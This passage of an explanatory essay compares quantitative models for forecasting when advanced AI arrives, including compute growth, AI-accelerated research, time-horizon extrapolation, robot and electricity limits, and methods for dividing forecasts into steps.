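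With the default settings, the model gave a 57% chance by 2030 and an 85% chance by 2050, with a median of 2029. Epoch AI says these figures illustrate what happens if trends continue and are not its overall view. The model samples the growth rates of algorithms, spending and chips separately, so a boom that raises all three occurs only by coincidence, which should make extreme dates too rare. But Epoch AI suspects that models like this one overstate the chance of very late dates, because they leave out the economic processes that drive the trends.

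### When progress pays for more progress

Useful AI brings in money for chips and can help with research. Tom Davidson added these feedback effects to Cotra's approach in a 2023 model, also for Open Philanthropy. He divided AI software and hardware research and development into many tasks. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of these tasks, research speeds up, and effective compute grows faster. With his original settings, the model predicted AGI in the early 2040s. With newer data on compute and algorithms, it predicts AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

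Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) extends the loop to the whole economy. AI does part of the world's work, output rises, and some of the extra output pays for chips and for research on chips and software. The stock of effective compute, C, changes each year by

dC/dt = sC − δC + I × H × S.

Here S is software efficiency, s is its growth rate, I is investment in new chips, H is the computing power a dollar buys, and δ is the share of computing capacity lost each year to wear and obsolescence (about 30%).

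According to this equation, better software and better chips are not perfect substitutes. Better software improves every chip a developer already owns, while a better chip design improves only new purchases. Suppose a developer owns chips that provide 100 units of compute and is about to buy 50 more. Doubling software efficiency would give it 300 units, but doubling the compute of each new chip would give it only 200. Adding up orders of magnitude treats the two doublings as equal.

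*GATE* also limits how far inference compute can replace training compute. One to two orders of magnitude of extra inference compute can replace about one order of magnitude of training compute, but only over a range of a few orders of magnitude. Beyond that, a developer has to train a larger model. A forecaster could handle other partial substitutes the same way, with an exchange rate and a limit.

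In GATE, economic output funds chips, chip research and software research, so users don't have to guess how strongly these are correlated. The model's forecasts therefore depend on how it represents investment. It assumes that a planner divides spending to maximise the long-run value of consumption, whereas real companies race one another and their investors sometimes panic. The basic version also assumes perfect foresight, though an optional extension lets the planner start out unsure how much compute AI needs and learn from experience.

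### Coding first

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, divides the question by the work that AI researchers do. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), AI automates coding first. It then acquires "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, after which it can improve itself without human researchers. Compute and algorithms still combine into effective compute, but each stage also speeds up the research that leads to the next, though a shortage of compute for experiments limits the speedup.

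The model requires an estimate of the effective compute needed for an automated coder, defined as AI so useful for coding that a leading company would sooner dismiss all its human programmers than stop using it. The forecasters originally made this estimate by extrapolating METR's time horizons, but they disagreed about what horizon would be long enough and weren't sure that any finite horizon would be. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding at those companies.

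In a simple version of the uplift method, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 grows exponentially:

uplift = 1 + (u − 1) × 2^(t/d).

u is the present uplift, t is the time from now and d is the doubling time. Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. That gives May 2028. But nobody knows the present uplift well. A METR study had found uplifts of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought these were too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 adds a year.

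The three methods gave similar dates, which Eli Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. This agreement would be stronger evidence if the methods were independent, but all three feed the same model of compute and research, and time horizons, uplift and revenue all rose as developers released the same new AI systems. Even with shared methods, the forecasters' overall median dates for an automated coder ranged from November 2027 (Kokotajlo) to January 2030 (Lifland), assuming that developers go as fast as they technically can. Lifland's 90th percentile was October 2070. Kokotajlo's median had been late 2029 at the end of 2025 and mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

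In autumn 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given this less than a 4% chance. They now expect a system that makes human AI researchers obsolete to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

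They reached this date partly by keeping only the model's runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7× in November 2026. The median date in those runs is February 2027. Simple extrapolations of other measures gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Keeping only the matching runs is sensible if the model is good and AI progress really is at the fast end of its predictions. But when an observation is that unlikely under the model, the model may be wrong, and the matching runs may match for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for a mistake in the model but reached no firm conclusion. METR's estimate is also imprecise. METR would not be surprised by an overall speedup from 1.3× to 3×, and 1.3× would have been much less unlikely under the model.

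Giving one shared cause so much weight makes a forecast sensitive to any new estimate of that cause. AI assistance affects every later stage of this model, so a single new estimate of its size moved the whole forecast. A lower estimate could move it back just as quickly.

### A single series and slower compute

The simplest forecast extends one measured trend. METR originally found that the 50% time horizon for software tasks had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a horizon of one month would arrive in 2029. This forecast doesn't require dividing progress into compute, algorithms, data and spending, because the slope already includes their combined effects. That avoids many guesses, but it assumes that these causes will keep growing as they have.

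Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what would happen if growth in compute slowed. In their model, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, A × C, where A is algorithmic efficiency and C is training compute. Algorithms improve as in Whitfill and Wu's formula, except that experiment compute, E, is the only input:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

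β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find, and λ sets the return to extra experiments. If experiment compute grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of the total, then

growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of total compute.

γ is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more training compute. Compute therefore counts twice, once by making training runs larger and once by paying for the experiments that improve algorithms. Time horizons and research compute had both grown at steady rates, so γ must have been roughly constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons.

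For future compute, the team used OpenAI's own spending forecast up to 2030, as reported by *The Information*, and assumed that spending would then keep growing at the 2029–2030 rate. It also assumed that computing per dollar would keep improving at its 2018–2025 pace. Under these assumptions, compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and then slows. Compared with the simple extrapolation, a one-month horizon arrives four years later at 50% reliability (2033 instead of 2029) and seven years later at 80% reliability.

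A slowdown delays distant milestones more than near ones because more of the progress needed to reach them comes after the slowdown begins. Suppose that horizons double every seven months for three years and every 14 months after that. A milestone six doublings away then arrives after 48 months instead of 42, a delay of six months. One nine doublings away arrives after 90 months instead of 63, a delay of 27 months.

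Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the theory on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, whose members differ in size but use nearly the same methods. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute in a roughly straight line over four orders of magnitude. Ten times the compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The line bent slightly downward at the top, however, and extending that bend makes the delays much longer. For example, the delay to a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven. They don't regard the evidence as decisive, because it comes from only two model families and they inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks.

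Their strongest assumption is that experiment compute is the only input to research, which means AI labour can't speed up progress on its own. They also tried a version that includes a growing number of human researchers. Halving the growth rate of compute then slowed the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%, so human researchers make little difference. A sudden abundance of AI researchers could make much more. If METR is right that AI is already speeding up progress at Anthropic, the assumption doesn't hold there, and slower growth in compute would cause shorter delays. The two forecasts therefore differ largely in whether they treat researchers and chips as substitutes.

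The dates in this forecast are probably too late, because horizons have grown faster than the seven-month trend since 2024. Its main point, that slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress, still holds if the trend is faster.

### Robots and electricity

| Forecast | What it divides | Robots | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Compute needed; algorithms, compute prices and spending | Motor control may slow algorithms; no term for bodies | No separate term |
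| Epoch AI's Direct Approach | The same, with ranges | No term | No term |
| Davidson | Research tasks, with feedback | Covers cognitive work only | No separate term |
| *GATE* | Compute, automation and the wider economy, with feedback | Treats manual and office work alike | A distant limit on heat; supply left for later versions |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | Coding, research taste and self-improvement | Covers cognitive work only | One possible reason for slower compute growth |
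| Time-horizon extrapolation | Nothing | No term | No term |

None of these models estimates how good robot hands will be or how many robots factories will build. That is reasonable for the forecasts of cognitive work, but *GATE* covers all labour. It ranks tasks on one scale of difficulty, and above a lower threshold the share that AI can do rises with the logarithm of effective compute. If the lower threshold were 10^30 operations and automating everything took 10^36, a system trained with 10^33 could do half of the work that AI could not do at the start. The formula doesn't distinguish accounting from plumbing, so it assumes that robots follow the same trend. Epoch AI acknowledges this weakness and says there were no good measurements for separating physical from cognitive work.

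The heat limit in GATE is much too high to represent the limit on electricity supply. It allows 2 × 10^38 operations a year, about as many as seven quadrillion H100 chips could perform. The model also makes rapid growth in the stock of chips increasingly expensive, which captures some of the delays in building factories and power supplies. But higher prices don't adequately represent a shortage in which nobody can deliver a turbine for five years.

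*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* also leaves out AI's effects on chip research, chip production and the wider economy. Lifland made his forecast of progress after automated coding somewhat faster to account for these effects, which might matter even within a year. He moved his date for automated coding later, partly because a shortage of suitable training data could slow progress more than the model assumes.

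### Does dividing a question improve the answer?

Research on human judgment gives limited support for dividing difficult questions. Donald MacGregor reviewed the evidence in *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* (2001). In experiments that he and J. Scott Armstrong published in 1994, 280 people estimated ten quantities, either directly or by estimating parts and multiplying them. Estimating the parts improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and very uncertain, but often made estimates of more familiar quantities worse. MacGregor concluded that people should divide a question when they can estimate the parts better than the whole, and combine estimates from several people and several ways of dividing it.

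He also warned that multiplied estimates are especially sensitive to correlated errors. Suppose a forecaster multiplies three estimates, each typically off by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel out and the product is typically off by a factor of about 3.3, but if they all point the same way, it is off by a factor of eight. This can easily happen when the forecaster is too pessimistic about AI in general.

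Effective compute is the kind of quantity that dividing seemed to help people estimate, since it spans many orders of magnitude and few people have a feel for its size. But these experiments concerned amounts with known answers, so they don't show that people become more accurate by multiplying the probabilities of events that may never happen.

The Forecasting Research Institute tested another approach in *Conditional Trees* (2024). A conditional tree links a distant outcome to earlier events that would change its probability. The institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, to produce 75 questions about events that could change the probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answers would change their views. On average, the interview questions that would be settled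 by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites.

That is evidence about choosing questions, not about accuracy. Only eight people judged how informative the questions were, and nobody can yet check their long-term forecasts. But the tree has a useful feature that a chain of required steps lacks, because it keeps both answers to each question:

P(X) = P(B) × P(X given B) + P(not B) × P(X given not B).

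For example, X could be advanced AI by 2040 and B could be chip production continuing to grow 2.5× a year until 2030. Suppose a forecaster gives B a 60% chance, and gives X a 40% chance if B happens and 15% if it does not. The overall chance of X is 24% + 6%, or 30%. Someone who treated B as a required step would count only the 24%. In 2030, when the outcome of B is known, the forecaster can use the tree to update from 30% to 40% if B happened, or to 15% if it did not.

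### Building the forecast

A forecaster should begin with the definition of advanced AI, because it determines whether robots belong in the calculation. The contest's definition requires robots because it covers nearly all valuable work, done at a price comparable to human labor. A forecast of automating the whole economy also requires them. Robots are not needed for an automated coder, an AI researcher that makes human ones obsolete, or AI that can do all office work. A 2027 date for automated AI research and a 0.4% chance of transformative AGI by 2043 are therefore answers to different questions.

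The next step is to combine the inputs that can substitute for one another into one total. These include algorithms, chip performance and spending, as well as training and inference to the extent that one can replace the other. The requirement should also have a range. In the invented example, the total had a 30% chance of reaching eight orders of magnitude.

A forecast should include each shared cause only once, before the gains it affects. In each run, a model could first draw the state of investment, the strength of AI assistance and whether governments or companies impose a long pause, then draw each gain given those conditions. A war over Taiwan, for instance, would reduce the supply of chips and perhaps raise spending on AI elsewhere. If the forecaster has already included these effects, adding a separate chance of "derailment by war" would count the same damage twice. With the shared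 cause from the example, the chance of reaching eight rises to 34%.

Complements need different treatment. Electricity, for instance, works best as a limit within the calculation. In the example, cheaper chips and higher spending are expected to increase physical compute by three orders of magnitude. Suppose there is only enough electricity for an increase of 3.5 orders of magnitude. Without that limit, physical compute would exceed 3.5 in about 35% of cases. Capping it at 3.5 in those cases lowers the chance of reaching eight from 34% to 29%. Multiplying 34% by the 65% chance of staying under the limit would give only 22%, because it would wrongly count every power shortage as a failure, including those that better algorithms make up for.

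A forecast should keep a separate step for any requirement that no amount of effective compute can meet. Under the contest's definition, these include robot bodies and practice at jobs where feedback takes months. The probability for each step should assume that the earlier steps have been met, so the estimate for robot bodies should assume that very capable AI is available to control robots and help design them. If adequate bodies exist in 60% of cases where the earlier steps have been met, the example's 29% probability falls to 17% for all work and stays at 29% for office work.

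The forecaster should work through all of this year by year, so that an early success in algorithms leaves more time to build robots and power stations. The forecaster can then repeat the forecast with a different division, such as a conditional tree or METR's time horizon adjusted for slower compute growth. If two methods disagree, the forecaster should look for an input that only one of them includes. For example, a time-horizon forecast may give an earlier date because it leaves out robots.
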